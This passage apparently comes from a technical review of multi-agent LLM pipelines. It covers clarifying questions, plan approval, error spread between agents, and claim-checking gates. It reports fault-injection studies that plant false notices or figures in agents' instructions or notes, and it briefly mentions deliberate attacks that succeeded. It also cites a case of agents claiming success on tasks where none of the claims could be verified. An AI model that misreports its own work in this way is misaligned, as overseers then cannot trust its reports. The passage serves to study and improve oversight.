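Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, yet it was right about whether to ask half the time because half the issues were complete. Llama 3.1 70B with the strong prompt asked about nearly everything. If only 20 of every 100 real requests were incomplete, Claude Sonnet 4 with the same prompt would ask questions on 16 of them and on roughly 2 of the 80 complete ones. Llama would ask questions on 19 of the incomplete requests and 74 of the complete ones, and a user who gets that many needless questions may stop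 answering them carefully.

What agents ask also matters. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions each that they couldn't answer from the code. When Qwen 3 Coder had to ask, it averaged six questions, including some it could have answered from the code.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks modeled on jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The agents questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further contact. They succeeded only if the software passed every acceptance test. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without any questions, 49% with questions, and 75% with the complete requirements from the start. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. Among the nine models that could ask questions, GPT-6 Astra did best, at 67%.

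These gains are much larger than in *Ambig-SWE*, at least partly because of the experiment's design. An agent fixing a bug can learn a lot from the existing code, but an agent building something new has less information. The acceptance tests also depend on details that an agent can rarely guess, such as how to start the program and what form its output takes. The prompt told the agents to ask about such details, so the experiment measures how much the answers help, not how often agents would ask unprompted.

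*SWE-Clar* also indirectly indicates how newer models handle details that arrive over several turns. Once the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the models gave incorrect answers about it in only 2.8% to 6.4% of cases, not counting partly correct answers. The agents couldn't write any software until they had finished asking questions, so they had no early attempt to build on. If they understood most of what the client told them, much of the gap between 49% and 75% probably comes from questions they never asked.

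An operator could add a checkpoint before the agent starts by asking it a few questions about the job and having someone who knows the intent mark the answers. When a model explained a requirement correctly, its software passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when its explanation was incorrect.

Agents still have difficulty noticing when to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods which leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. Its own method, which searches widely for possible questions and then filters them, did better with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training also helps. In *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), a model trained to ask did so on about 64% of problems that needed clarification, and its rate of good questions was more than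 double that of untrained models.

An agent can leave some questions until later. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) varied when agents received missing information. Clarifying the goal helped only within about the first 10% of a run, while supplying missing inputs helped until about halfway. For the bus report, the city would have to define "cost" at the start, but it could supply the mileage of its current buses later. In 300 sessions where models chose when to ask, they asked about goals far too late, and one leading model never asked at all.

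### Approving the plan

An agent asks a clarifying question only if it notices that something is unclear. Having a person approve the plan can catch misreadings the agent hasn't noticed, because the agent writes down what it intends to do and the person compares that with what they wanted. If the researcher's plan is to "compare purchase prices", a city official can spot the misreading from that one line.

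*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes such a gate for an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. A panel shows the objective the agent derived from the operator's message, the samples it may use, the budget and the method. Nothing can run until a person approves this plan. After that, a program checks every submission against it, and the person doesn't have to sign off again.

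In another laboratory project, *PACE-SIMS* (2026), an agent planned ion-beam measurements of a material. The researchers and the agent spent twelve turns revising the plan before approval. One revision corrected a movement range that would have put every registered measuring position out of reach. The project shows that plan approval can prevent a wasted experiment, but not how often it does, because there was no comparison run without the approval step.

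GitLab, which makes a software development platform, advises teams to put their main human checkpoint on the plan. It argues that reviewing finished code can catch implementation errors but rarely reverses a bad plan. GitLab presents this as its practice and offers no measurements to support it.

The argument is sound, within limits. An end reviewer of the bus report can confirm that the prices match their sources, the columns add up and the conclusion follows, all without knowing what the city intended. An agent's own tests have the same weakness because the agent bases them on the same reading of the request as its work. In *SWE-Clar*, agents could test their software before submitting it, but 94 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 100 attempts without questions failed the client's acceptance tests. Those tests were also an end review, and they worked because the people and the model that wrote them knew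 the complete requirements. Since plan approval and end review both need someone who knows the intent, it usually takes less effort to involve that person before the agent does the work.

Checking a plan can miss a misunderstanding if the plan's wording is vague. If the researcher's plan says "compare the costs of both types of bus", the official may approve it while thinking of costs over the vehicles' whole life, even if the researcher means something else. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system in which the agent reviews a plan for ambiguity before carrying it out. If it finds an unresolved choice with serious consequences, it asks about it before doing any work that depends on it. The agent must still notice the ambiguity, but a written plan gives it something more definite to examine than a one-line request.

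### When the user doesn't know yet

Some users learn what they want only from a finished draft, so an agent cannot always settle their intent at the start. For example, a city official may not realize that charging stations matter until a report arrives without them, and no question about "cost" would have revealed this.

The main experiments can't measure how common this is, because every simulated user had the complete requirements from the beginning. They may therefore overstate how much asking questions helps with real users who are still making up their minds. Li and colleagues also examined real conversations between clients and freelancers. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. The timestamps don't show whether the freelancers had started building when the later ones appeared, so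 some may be reactions to a draft and others answers to late questions.

A quick, rough draft can be a better way to find out what an undecided user wants than a list of questions, if the agent hasn't put much work into it or done anything irreversible. Reviews by a person later in the run can serve the same purpose. The results with GPT-4o suggest, though, that once the official has reacted to the draft, the operator should combine the original request and the new wishes into one instruction and start a fresh run, instead of telling the same agent to revise its draft.

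## Errors passed between agents: experiments in which they fade and in which they spread

An agent that receives an error at a hand-off can repeat it, correct it or leave it out. Two experiments from 2026 measured how often each happens. Errors faded from agent to agent in one experiment, but in the other a single false notice spread through nearly every system the researchers tested. An operator who relies on the first result can leave later stages to remove earlier errors, whereas the second result is a reason to put a checkpoint at every hand-off.

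### Chains in which errors faded

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had chains of language-model agents write about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. The first agent wrote a response. Each later agent read the original prompt and all earlier responses, then wrote an updated response. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, and scored all 1,250 responses.

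They were looking for hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no factual support. To score a response, they split it into single factual claims and rated each claim between 0 and 1 in two ways. The first rating comes from a formula. It uses *s*, the claim's closeness in meaning to the nearest entry in a list of verified facts, and ψ, its resemblance to known patterns of fabrication:

*r* = ((1 − *s*) + λψ) / (1 + λ),

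where λ sets how much the patterns count. The second rating comes from a language model that sorts each claim into one of five categories, from correct to fabricated. The hallucination score is a weighted average of the two ratings over all the claims in the response, with more weight on the formula when the list of facts covers the subject well.

A score of 0.27 therefore doesn't mean that 27% of the claims are false. ψ never reaches zero, so even a perfectly supported claim scores above zero. Closeness in meaning is also a weak test for wrong figures, because two sentences that differ only in a price can count as nearly identical. An agent can also improve the average by deleting a doubtful claim instead of correcting it.

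In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. The researchers measured factual accuracy separately, as agreement with the verified facts. It fell less, from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains and from 0.795 to 0.790 in the two-agent chains.

Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next by matching each claim to the most similar one in the next response. On average, the next agent corrected 35% of the claims, weakened 19%, deleted 11%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. Another 4% were true claims that the next agent distorted or needlessly removed. The lower score therefore reflects both real corrections and lost content, and the lost content probably explains the small drop in accuracy.

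Much of the improvement may come from the choice of models rather than from passing text along. The published average for Llama 3 70B, 0.272413, matches the average for the last agent in three-agent chains to six decimal places, and the average for GPT-5.3 matches the average for first agents just as exactly. The figures would match this way if GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. In that case, the main comparison can't separate the effect of coming last from the effect of using Llama 3 70B.

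Comparing all six possible orders helps to separate them. Chains ending with Llama 3 70B had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while chains ending with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 as a first agent, so it did better with two earlier drafts in front of it than alone, but the difference of about 0.09 is only a little more than half of the fall in the main result. The chains ending with GPT-5.3 also had factual accuracy of about 0.79, practically the same as GPT-5.3 alone, so the drop in accuracy may also be mostly a difference between models.

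A single agent given retrieved documents was more accurate than the chain of agents, with a factual accuracy of 0.815, but its hallucination score of 0.352 was worse. Each three-agent chain took about 33 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for one response from GPT-5.3.

Jamshidi and colleagues describe two experiments that would have been especially useful here, one with chains of five and seven agents and one with planted errors, but they report no separate figures for either. Their equations imply that the score levels off in long chains, because each agent's score is a fixed fraction of the previous agent's score plus a fixed amount that depends on the prompt. In the three-agent chains, the score had not begun to level off. It fell by about 0.071 at the first hand-off and 0.079 at the second, calculated from the published averages.

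### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, used fault injection to follow a single error in each of six agent frameworks. In their set-up, LangChain and MetaGPT formed chains, LangGraph and CrewAI formed stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL formed meshes. They wrote an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved, and placed it in the system instructions of the agent that started the work. They counted another agent as having adopted the notice if it repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it.

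In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In LangChain, an average of 89% had. In chain topologies the notice advanced one agent at a time, in stars it reached all the workers as soon as the hub had adopted it, and in meshes it reached every agent within three steps. The agents assigned to review the work also adopted the notice.

The first agent had good reason to believe the notice because it appeared in the system instructions, where a developer tells an agent how to do its job. The reviewer at the end of the LangChain pipeline probably could not tell that the notice was out of date, because it read only what the earlier agents had produced. Adding a reviewer helps little if it has no other evidence, just as a second check helps little if it reads the same faulty notes as the first.

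When the researchers gave the same systems a false claim with less authority behind it, as a bare statement in an ordinary message, the claim almost never reached the final product. The exception was MetaGPT on multi-step calculation problems, where the claim got through in 47% of runs. Deliberate attacks, which made the false claim look like a legitimate part of the job, succeeded much more often.

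### A model of how an error spreads

To explain these patterns, Xie and colleagues built a model that treats an error like an infection. In the model, *sᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* relies on the error in round *t*, and it changes according to two parameters. Transmission, β, is the chance that a message from one agent that relies on the error leads an agent that reads it to adopt the error. Recovery, δ, is the chance that an agent that has adopted the error drops it in the next round, for whatever reason.

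Suppose the writer in the bus report reads messages from two agents that both rely on a wrong price, and β is 0.5. The chance that neither message persuades the writer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the chance of adoption is 0.75. If it isn't certain that agent *j* relies on the error, its message persuades the reader with probability β*sⱼ*. The chance that at least one message succeeds is then

1 − ∏(1 − β*sⱼ*(*t*)),

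where ∏ stands for multiplying over all the agents *j* whose output agent *i* reads. An agent relies on the error in the next round either because it already did and hasn't recovered, or because it didn't and a message has now persuaded it:

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*sⱼ*(*t*))].

When the error is still rare, all these probabilities are small. Nearly every agent is still free of the error, so 1 − *sᵢ* is close to 1. The chance that two messages persuade the same agent at once is negligible, so the expression in square brackets is close to β times the sum of the *sⱼ*. The equation simplifies to

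*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)*sᵢ*(*t*) + β × (sum of *sⱼ*(*t*) over the agents that *i* reads).

Whether the error now grows depends on how many routes it can take through the network. The spectral radius, ρ, is the long-run factor by which the number of possible routes grows with each extra hop. In a mesh of five agents, each agent can send a message to the other four, so ρ is 4. In a star with one hub and four workers, the hub can send a message to four workers, but each worker can send it only to the hub. The number of routes therefore quadruples every two hops, which averages to a factor of 2 per hop, so ρ is 2.

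In each round, the error keeps a share 1 − δ of its hold on the agents that already have it and gains about βρ through new routes. It grows if (1 − δ) + βρ is greater than 1, which is the same as

βρ > δ.

The researchers estimated β and δ by running networks of five agents for five rounds, 20 times per topology. For the mesh, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025, so βρ was 1.48, about 60 times as large as δ. For the star, β was 0.67 and δ was zero. Any network in which a message can return to its sender has a spectral radius (ρ) of at least 1, so the error grows whenever β exceeds δ. With recovery this low, the criterion therefore doesn't distinguish one such network from another.

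The near-zero recovery is also weak evidence about how agents treat false statements. For these estimates, the researchers tracked a meaningless random codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the codeword. An agent has a reason to drop a wrong price that conflicts with its source, but the codeword couldn't conflict with anything.

### Why the criterion fails for a pipeline

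In a strictly one-way chain, a message can travel no further than the last agent. The number of routes falls to zero once the message reaches the end, instead of growing with each hop, so ρ is zero. The criterion then requires zero to be greater than δ, which is never true. Taken literally, it implies that no error can ever spread widely in a pipeline.

The study's own data contradict this. Its "layered" network is a one-way chain of five agents, each reading only the one before it. There, β was 0.92 and δ was 0.005, so the criterion rules out growth, yet 92% of the agents had the codeword by the last round. The criterion describes what happens to a small error over unlimited hops, but a four-stage pipeline has only three hand-offs, which are enough for an error to reach the final output.

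The full adoption equation still works for a chain, and only the shortcut based on the spectral radius fails. But the fit is a weak test even of the full equation, because the researchers started every agent in the model at the average infection rate observed after the first round. The fit therefore doesn't show whether the model could predict an error's path from one infected agent.

A second version of the layered network adds each possible return route with a probability of 30%. If at least one is added, two neighboring agents can write to each other, and ρ rises from zero to at least 1. There is a 24% chance that none is added, which leaves the original chain. Pipelines in which a reviewer can send comments back to an earlier agent also contain such a loop, which can carry errors as well as corrections.

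In a one-way pipeline where every agent works once and reads only the previous output, an error from the first stage survives *k* hand-offs with probability β*ᵏ*, if each hand-off is independent of the others. With β at 0.92, an error has a 78% chance of surviving the three hand-offs of a four-stage pipeline. A gate that removes 80% of errors at any one of these hand-offs reduces this to about 16%. In this calculation, the gate's position affects the amount of rework but not the survival rate.

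### Hubs, workers and late corrections

The model also suggests that an error does more damage when it starts at the hub of a star than when it starts with one of the workers. Xie and colleagues tested both cases. An error planted at the hub infected 100% of the system in both LangGraph and CrewAI, while the infection rate from a worker was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

This difference is much larger than the network alone would produce. In the model, early growth in a star of four agents is only about 1.7 times as great for an error at the hub as for one at a worker, while the measured ratios were 10 and 6. The low rates are also odd. If they are shares of the agents, as elsewhere in the study, a worker that adopted the error and told nobody would already produce a rate of 25%, so the worker must often have failed to adopt it, perhaps because the hub never gave that worker anything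 to do. The hubs may therefore have screened out fewer errors than the figures suggest.

Even so, an operator who can place only one gate in a star has good reason to put it on the hub's outgoing messages, because every worker depends on them. The early stages of a pipeline have a similar influence on the later ones.

A test of late correction was less informative. The researchers intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 of a run and counted the "polluted rounds" that had built up by then, which came to 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 respectively. They interpret the increase as growing resistance to correction, but the measure counts only the faulty material produced before the intervention, not whether the correction succeeded or how much work it took. Some increase was inevitable, because a later intervention gives an error more time to spread. The count also grew less between steps 4 and 6 than between steps 2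 and 4, so there is no sign of the accelerating costs that some software engineers attribute to late fixes.

### A gate for single claims

The most useful part of the study for pipeline operators is a gate that reads every message between agents before delivery. A small language model splits the message into single claims, and a second program compares each claim with a record of claims already confirmed. The record also stores where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. The gate then gives each claim one of three labels:

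- A green claim follows from the confirmed record. The gate passes it on and adds it to the record.
- A red claim contradicts the record. The gate holds the message back and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
- A yellow claim neither follows from the record nor contradicts it.

In the bus report, the researcher might write that a battery guarantee lasts ten years and that the depot has room for 60 chargers. If the record contains a confirmed guarantee of eight years, the first claim is red and the researcher has to correct it. If the record contains nothing about the depot, the second claim is yellow. After a limited number of rewrites, the gate removes claims that are still red and passes on yellow ones with a warning, so that an unresolved dispute can't block the run forever.

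Most new information starts out yellow, so the gate's policy for yellow claims matters a great deal. The low-intervention policy passes yellow claims on with a warning and keeps them out of the confirmed record. The balanced policy has a language model verify yellow claims against outside evidence if they come from hubs, such as agents that summarize or decide. The strict policy verifies all yellow claims.

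The researchers tested the gate in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, planting one false claim in every run. They compared it with self-review, in which each agent checks and revises its own message before sending it. The token and time figures below are averages over the runs that ended with a usable product free of the planted claim. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write, and by which providers usually charge.)

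| Check | Usable and free of the false claim | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Gate, low-intervention | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Gate, balanced | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Gate, strict | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The low-intervention policy uses the fewest tokens and provides most of the benefit. Switching to the strict policy adds five percentage points but uses 2.7 times as many tokens.

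Checks that worked on larger units usually kept the false claim out of the final product but often left that product unusable. One check judged whole messages and replaced unsafe ones with a placeholder. It kept the false claim out of 79% of final products, but only 11% of runs produced something both clean and usable. Another check, which restricted which agents could hand work to each other, kept the claim out of 76% of final products, and 16% of runs produced something clean and usable. If a placeholder replaces a whole table of prices, the agent that receives it has nothing to work from, whereas a gate that rejects only one claim can let the remaining prices through after a rewrite.

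The gate also has to act on what it finds. When the researchers switched off blocking and returning but left the screening on, only 3% of final products were free of the false claim, compared with 2% without a gate. Screening without enforcement was therefore the worst option, because it used nearly five times as many tokens as a run without a gate and barely improved the results.

Whether the gate saves tokens depends on how common such errors are. Suppose an operator can recognize a bad result and run the task again, failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones, and error-free runs always succeed. If every run contains an error like the planted one, a good result takes about 40,000 tokens with self-review and 24,000 with the low-intervention gate. If no run does, the gate uses 67% more tokens for the same result. The two methods use the same number of tokens when about two-thirds of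 runs contain such an error. Few pipelines are that unreliable, so the main reason to use the gate is usually to prevent harm from errors that nobody would recognize at the end, rather than to save tokens.

Every test run contained a planted claim, so the tests don't show how often the gate would delay or damage sound work. The gate also checked claims against a collection of facts that the researchers had built. An operator who already had a reliable collection of facts on electric buses would need much less research from the agents.

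Estimates of transmission suggest that the gate slows the spread of errors but does not rule it out. In LangGraph, β fell from 0.42 to 0.07 under the low-intervention policy, and the share of agents infected at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But βρ was still greater than δ, so the model predicts that the error would have kept growing in a longer run. Results from short runs may therefore be too optimistic for systems whose agents talk to one another for hours.

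### What "17 times" measures

A third study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), appears to show far greater amplification than either of these. It compared single agents with several kinds of team and reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, agents that debated among themselves 7.8 times, teams that mixed central control with direct contact 5.1 times, and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times.

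In the independent design, several agents work on the task without communicating, and a program joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralized design, an orchestrator agent divides the work, tracks its progress over several rounds and reviews the results before combining them. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft.

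The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which estimate, from the tokens in the records of each run, how much extra work results from failures of coordination. A revised version of the study, which covers 260 combinations of model, design and task set, distinguishes them from the task-level factor. That factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and it lies between about 1.1 and 1.3. Teams couldn't have failed on 17 times as many tasks, because single agents already failed on about 53% on average. Independent teams failed on 63%, or about 1.2 times as many.

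The description in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google Research's blog post about the study, is easier to misread. It defines error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, but such a rate couldn't be greater than 1. Independent agents also can't pass errors to one another, since they never read one another's work. Their mistakes enter the combined answer without review.

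Even as a measure of extra work, the error amplification factor doesn't help predict success. Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant link between it and performance once they controlled for each team's other features. They attribute the differences between designs mainly to efficiency and overhead.

The success rates give some support to central review. Centralized teams did better than independent ones on five of the six sets of tasks. On software repair, for example, they solved 51% of problems, compared with 44% for independent teams. The exception was a set of command-line tasks, where centralized teams succeeded 28% of the time and independent teams 35%. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of a gate, because the orchestrator does much more than review and centralized teams used far more tokens.

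In the Minecraft experiments, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. None of the teams was a one-way pipeline, but the results are still a reason for caution about splitting a sequential task. In one type of run, a team assigned one agent to find a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although the first two jobs didn't need separate agents. The team spent its limited budget on messages. Performance can drop in this way even when no agent passes on a mistake, and a gate would then only add to the overhead.

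### Why errors faded in one experiment and spread in the other

Kim's amplification factors therefore have little bearing on the conflict between Jamshidi's results for chains and Xie's results for frameworks. The conflict also doesn't come from how much of the earlier work agents could read. In Jamshidi's chains, every agent saw the original prompt and all earlier outputs. In Xie's LangChain pipeline, each agent also received the accumulated outputs of earlier agents, and in AutoGen every agent read the whole conversation.

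The important difference is whether the agents could check those outputs against what they had learned in training. A model that has learned about photosynthesis can reject a wrong statement about it even if every earlier agent repeated it. Jamshidi's chains also combined models from three companies, which are less likely to share the same mistake. Xie's agents were told that a project's data source had moved, a local fact that no model could have learned in training, and the notice came from an authority they had reason to trust.

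Xie's model does not account for this difference. In its equations, reading more messages can only increase an agent's chance of adopting an error, because the messages carry only the error. A correct draft read alongside a wrong one helps the agent only through the constant δ. The model is therefore a better fit for errors about local facts that nobody can check than for errors about textbook facts that most agents know.

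The two experiments also counted different things. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in a response, while Xie and colleagues followed one error. Both results can hold in the same pipeline. In Jamshidi's chains, about half of the tracked claims survived a hand-off in some form, whether unchanged, weakened, worse or transformed. At that rate, an error has about a 12% chance of surviving three hand-offs, compared with 78% at the rate in Xie's chain. But if the first output contains ten independent errors, there is still a chance of roughly 74% that at least one of them reaches the end. Errors can fade on average while most reports still contain one. (The survival figure is rough, because some of the tracked claims were true to begin with.)

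The most plausible reading is that later agents correct errors they can recognize from their own knowledge and pass on those they can't, but no one has yet published a direct test, which would plant both a textbook error and a local one in the same chain. In the bus report, the analyst will probably notice a claim that electric buses need regular oil changes, but it can't tell that the researcher wrote down last year's price or the wrong annual mileage for the city's current buses. A gate that can verify only some claims should start with these local figures and facts, and it needs access to the price list and the city's records to check them. Neither experiment shows whether the same check would have worked as well at the end. An experiment with a four-agent pipeline on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, makes that comparison directly.

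## A four-agent financial report: the same check at every hand-off and at the end

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline much like the one for the bus report. They planted false figures in the first agent's notes, then compared an automatic check at every hand-off with the same check on only the finished text. The final report contained 16% of the planted figures with checks at every hand-off, and 58% with only the end check. They conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all. Their paper, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is the most direct test of the question so far, but the two arrangements differed in more than timing.

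### From a wrong figure to an approved text

The pipeline answers questions about company accounts. A researcher agent extracts figures from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the narrative for internal consistency. Each agent after the researcher sees only the text the previous agent wrote, not the filings.

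The questions come from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings, with answers and evidence from expert annotators. Singh and Pawar used 140 of them, leaving out ten that led to answers with no number to falsify. GPT-4o-mini expanded each question into an assignment with several parts. When the researcher agent finished its notes, a program changed two or three of the numbers. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. This fault injection produced 346 errors, in 270 dollar amounts, 27 other large numbers and 49 percentages.

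An error in Boeing's cost of goods sold can spread through the later stages. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the notes give $71.2 billion, a difference of 12.8%, which is slightly below the stated minimum. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The writer reports that Boeing faced significant cost headwinds and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, with no filing to consult, approves the text as a well-structured analysis with sound reasoning.

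At each step the error becomes harder to check. Anyone with the filing can compare $71.2 billion with the number printed there. To check the 8.3% increase, they need both years' costs and have to redo the division. On the example's numbers, the previous year's costs were about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would mean a fall of about 4%. The remark about supply chains is even harder to check because it contains no number. A checker would have to notice that it explains an increase when, on these numbers, costs fell.

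### Detection after each stage

To measure this loss, Singh and Pawar checked the text after every stage in two ways. They told a model judge, GPT-4o, to look for suspicious claims as a forensic auditor would, but gave it no sources. A program called the reference matcher compared the numbers in the text with FinanceBench's answers and evidence and with the researcher's notes from before any error was planted, allowing differences of up to 1%.

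| Text examined | Model judge | Reference matcher | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final text | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline happens before the reviewer starts. The analyst's work lowers the matcher's score by 19 points, and the writer's work lowers it by another 8. The reviewer has little effect because it edits the text without transforming it.

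Some of the errors had probably disappeared from the text, although Singh and Pawar interpret the decline as errors becoming invisible. They calculated every rate over all 346 planted figures, so a figure that the writer left out would normally count as a miss. In a later experiment without any checks, only 66% of the planted figures were still in the writer's narrative and 61% in the final text. That experiment used a different model, so the two sets of numbers can't be directly subtracted, but they are close enough to suggest that omission accounts for a good part of the matcher's decline. Omission may also explain some of the 82 figures that neither checker found in the final text, which Singh and Pawar describe as surviving undetected.

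The matcher still found two-thirds of the errors at the end, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the information needed for checking is gone by then. The final narrative often repeats the raw figure, as the Boeing text does, and a program with the right reference can check it there as easily as in the notes.

The judge's results show how many errors a checker misses when it has no sources. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's notes, the easiest of the four texts, to several models without the filings. Llama 3 70B found 51% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%, DeepSeek-V3.2 76% and Qwen3.5-397B 87%. The models did best on percentages, where they caught between 71% and 98% of errors, because a growth rate that is off by ten points often looks absurd. They caught between 49% and 86% of errors in dollar amounts, where a wrong figure such as $71.2 billion looks plausible to a reader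 who doesn't know that the correct one is $63.1 billion. Singh and Pawar give no false alarm rates for these models, so even the 87% could partly reflect a model that also flags many correct figures.

### The same program in two places

In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran all four agents under three conditions. In the first, nothing checked the agents' work. In the second, a matcher that tolerated differences of up to 2% checked the reviewer's final text and recorded the results. In the third, the same matcher checked the work at each of the three hand-offs, marked the numbers it rejected, and instructed the next agent to use the corrected figures.

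| | No check | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures in the final text | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The effect of the gates is far too large to be due to chance. Of the 346 planted figures, 159 survived with the end check but not with the gates, and 13 survived with the gates but not with the end check. The survival rates show that the paper's appendix swaps the labels on these two counts. The gates made no calls to a language model and added only about 0.9 seconds to a run in which each agent took three to five seconds.

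Correcting the figures worked less well than removing them. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught a planted figure, the next agent dropped it without adding the true one, leaving a gap in the analysis. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for most of the fall in quality from 4.44 to 3.93, and propose giving agents the correct value instead of an annotation. They add that the score measures internal consistency without reference to the filings, so a fluent report about a false $71.2 billion can score higher than an accurate one with a gap. That objection to the score is fair, but missing figures do also make a report worse.

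How much quality fell is uncertain. The end check couldn't change the text, so the reports in the first two columns presumably came from the same process run twice, yet their scores differ by 0.28. If that gap is ordinary variation between runs, the gates lowered quality by between 0.23 and 0.51. The 2.3-point difference in survival between those columns is probably also variation. The correction rate was already about 26% without any correction step, perhaps because the notes sometimes gave the true figure in a second place, so the gates added about 27 points rather than 54.

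Singh and Pawar also report that only one of the gates' 266 interventions rejected a correct value. But 266 is exactly the number of planted figures the gates caught, so the count seems to cover only cases where there was an error to find. It is little evidence of how often the gates rejected correct numbers elsewhere in the text. The analyst might correctly calculate a growth rate that isn't in the reference, and if a gate rejected it, the report would be missing another figure.

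### An end check with no power to correct

The gates and the end check differed in more than placement, although Singh and Pawar write that their design isolates placement as the only variable. The gates could trigger corrections, while the end check could only record errors. An end check that only records errors can't lower the survival rate, however many it finds. Similarly, Xie and colleagues' gate achieved little when it could only screen messages. The gates also had three chances to intervene, and the end check had one.

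Most of the 42-point difference could come from the power to correct errors rather than the timing of the checks. Suppose the end check caught 67.1% of the planted figures still in the text, the matcher's rate for final texts in the first experiment, and every report it sent back returned without them. Survival would then fall from 58.4% to about 19%, close to the 16.2% with gates. This calculation is rough because the two experiments used different models and some of the redone reports would contain new mistakes.

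In the missing comparison, an end reviewer would have the filings and could return the report to whichever agent has to redo its part. The researchers would allow both arrangements the same number of corrections and record rework and factual accuracy as well as survival. Gates would probably still lead to less rework, but whether they would also lead to more accurate reports is an open question.

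The nearest evidence comes from coding. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of adding checks to a single coding agent, with seven models. Some designs reminded the agent, as it worked, to check its recent changes. In others, a second model, the critic, examined the finished work. The critic was given the task, could run its own tests in the agent's working environment, and returned its findings to the agent for repair. On 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, reminders raised the average success rate by 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points and the critic raised it by 5.9 to 9.5 points. Runs with a critic cost 13% to 25% more than runs without.

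An end review with sources and authority can therefore be very useful. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared the work finished. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the network address, found that the pattern missed it, and sent the work back. The agent fixed the pattern and passed. But the critic's review sometimes came too late. In another task, it confirmed a real defect, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent finished the repair.

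This comparison doesn't isolate timing either. The reminders prompted the agent to check its own work, while the critic was a separate model with a fresh view. When Zhang and colleagues had the agent recheck its own work at the end, the gains on Terminal-Bench were only 0.7 to 6.0 points, so much of the critic's advantage seems to come from using a separate model. A finished program is also easier to check than a finished report, because the critic can run the program.

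A smaller test supports the same conclusion. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes agents that carried out eight machine-learning tasks. When only a prompt governed their claims, the agents claimed success on all eight, and none of the claims could be verified. When a program checked the claims against the experiment's stored records, two of the eight failed verification. Eight tasks are too few to estimate a rate, but this check also came after the work, and it could consult evidence and reject claims.

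### What each gate caught

Singh and Pawar go on to advise operators where to put a limited number of gates. Gate 1, after the researcher, caught 75.4% of the planted figures, gate 2 caught 51.7% and gate 3 caught 10.7%. They subtract each rate from 100% to get an escape probability, *s*, and multiply these to predict survival in a pipeline of *n* agents:

P(survival) = *s₁* × *s₂* × … × *sₙ₋₁*.

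For their own pipeline, this gives a predicted survival rate of 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%. The measured rate was 16.2%, and they attribute the difference to errors that the gates missed because an agent had rounded a value or written it in another format.

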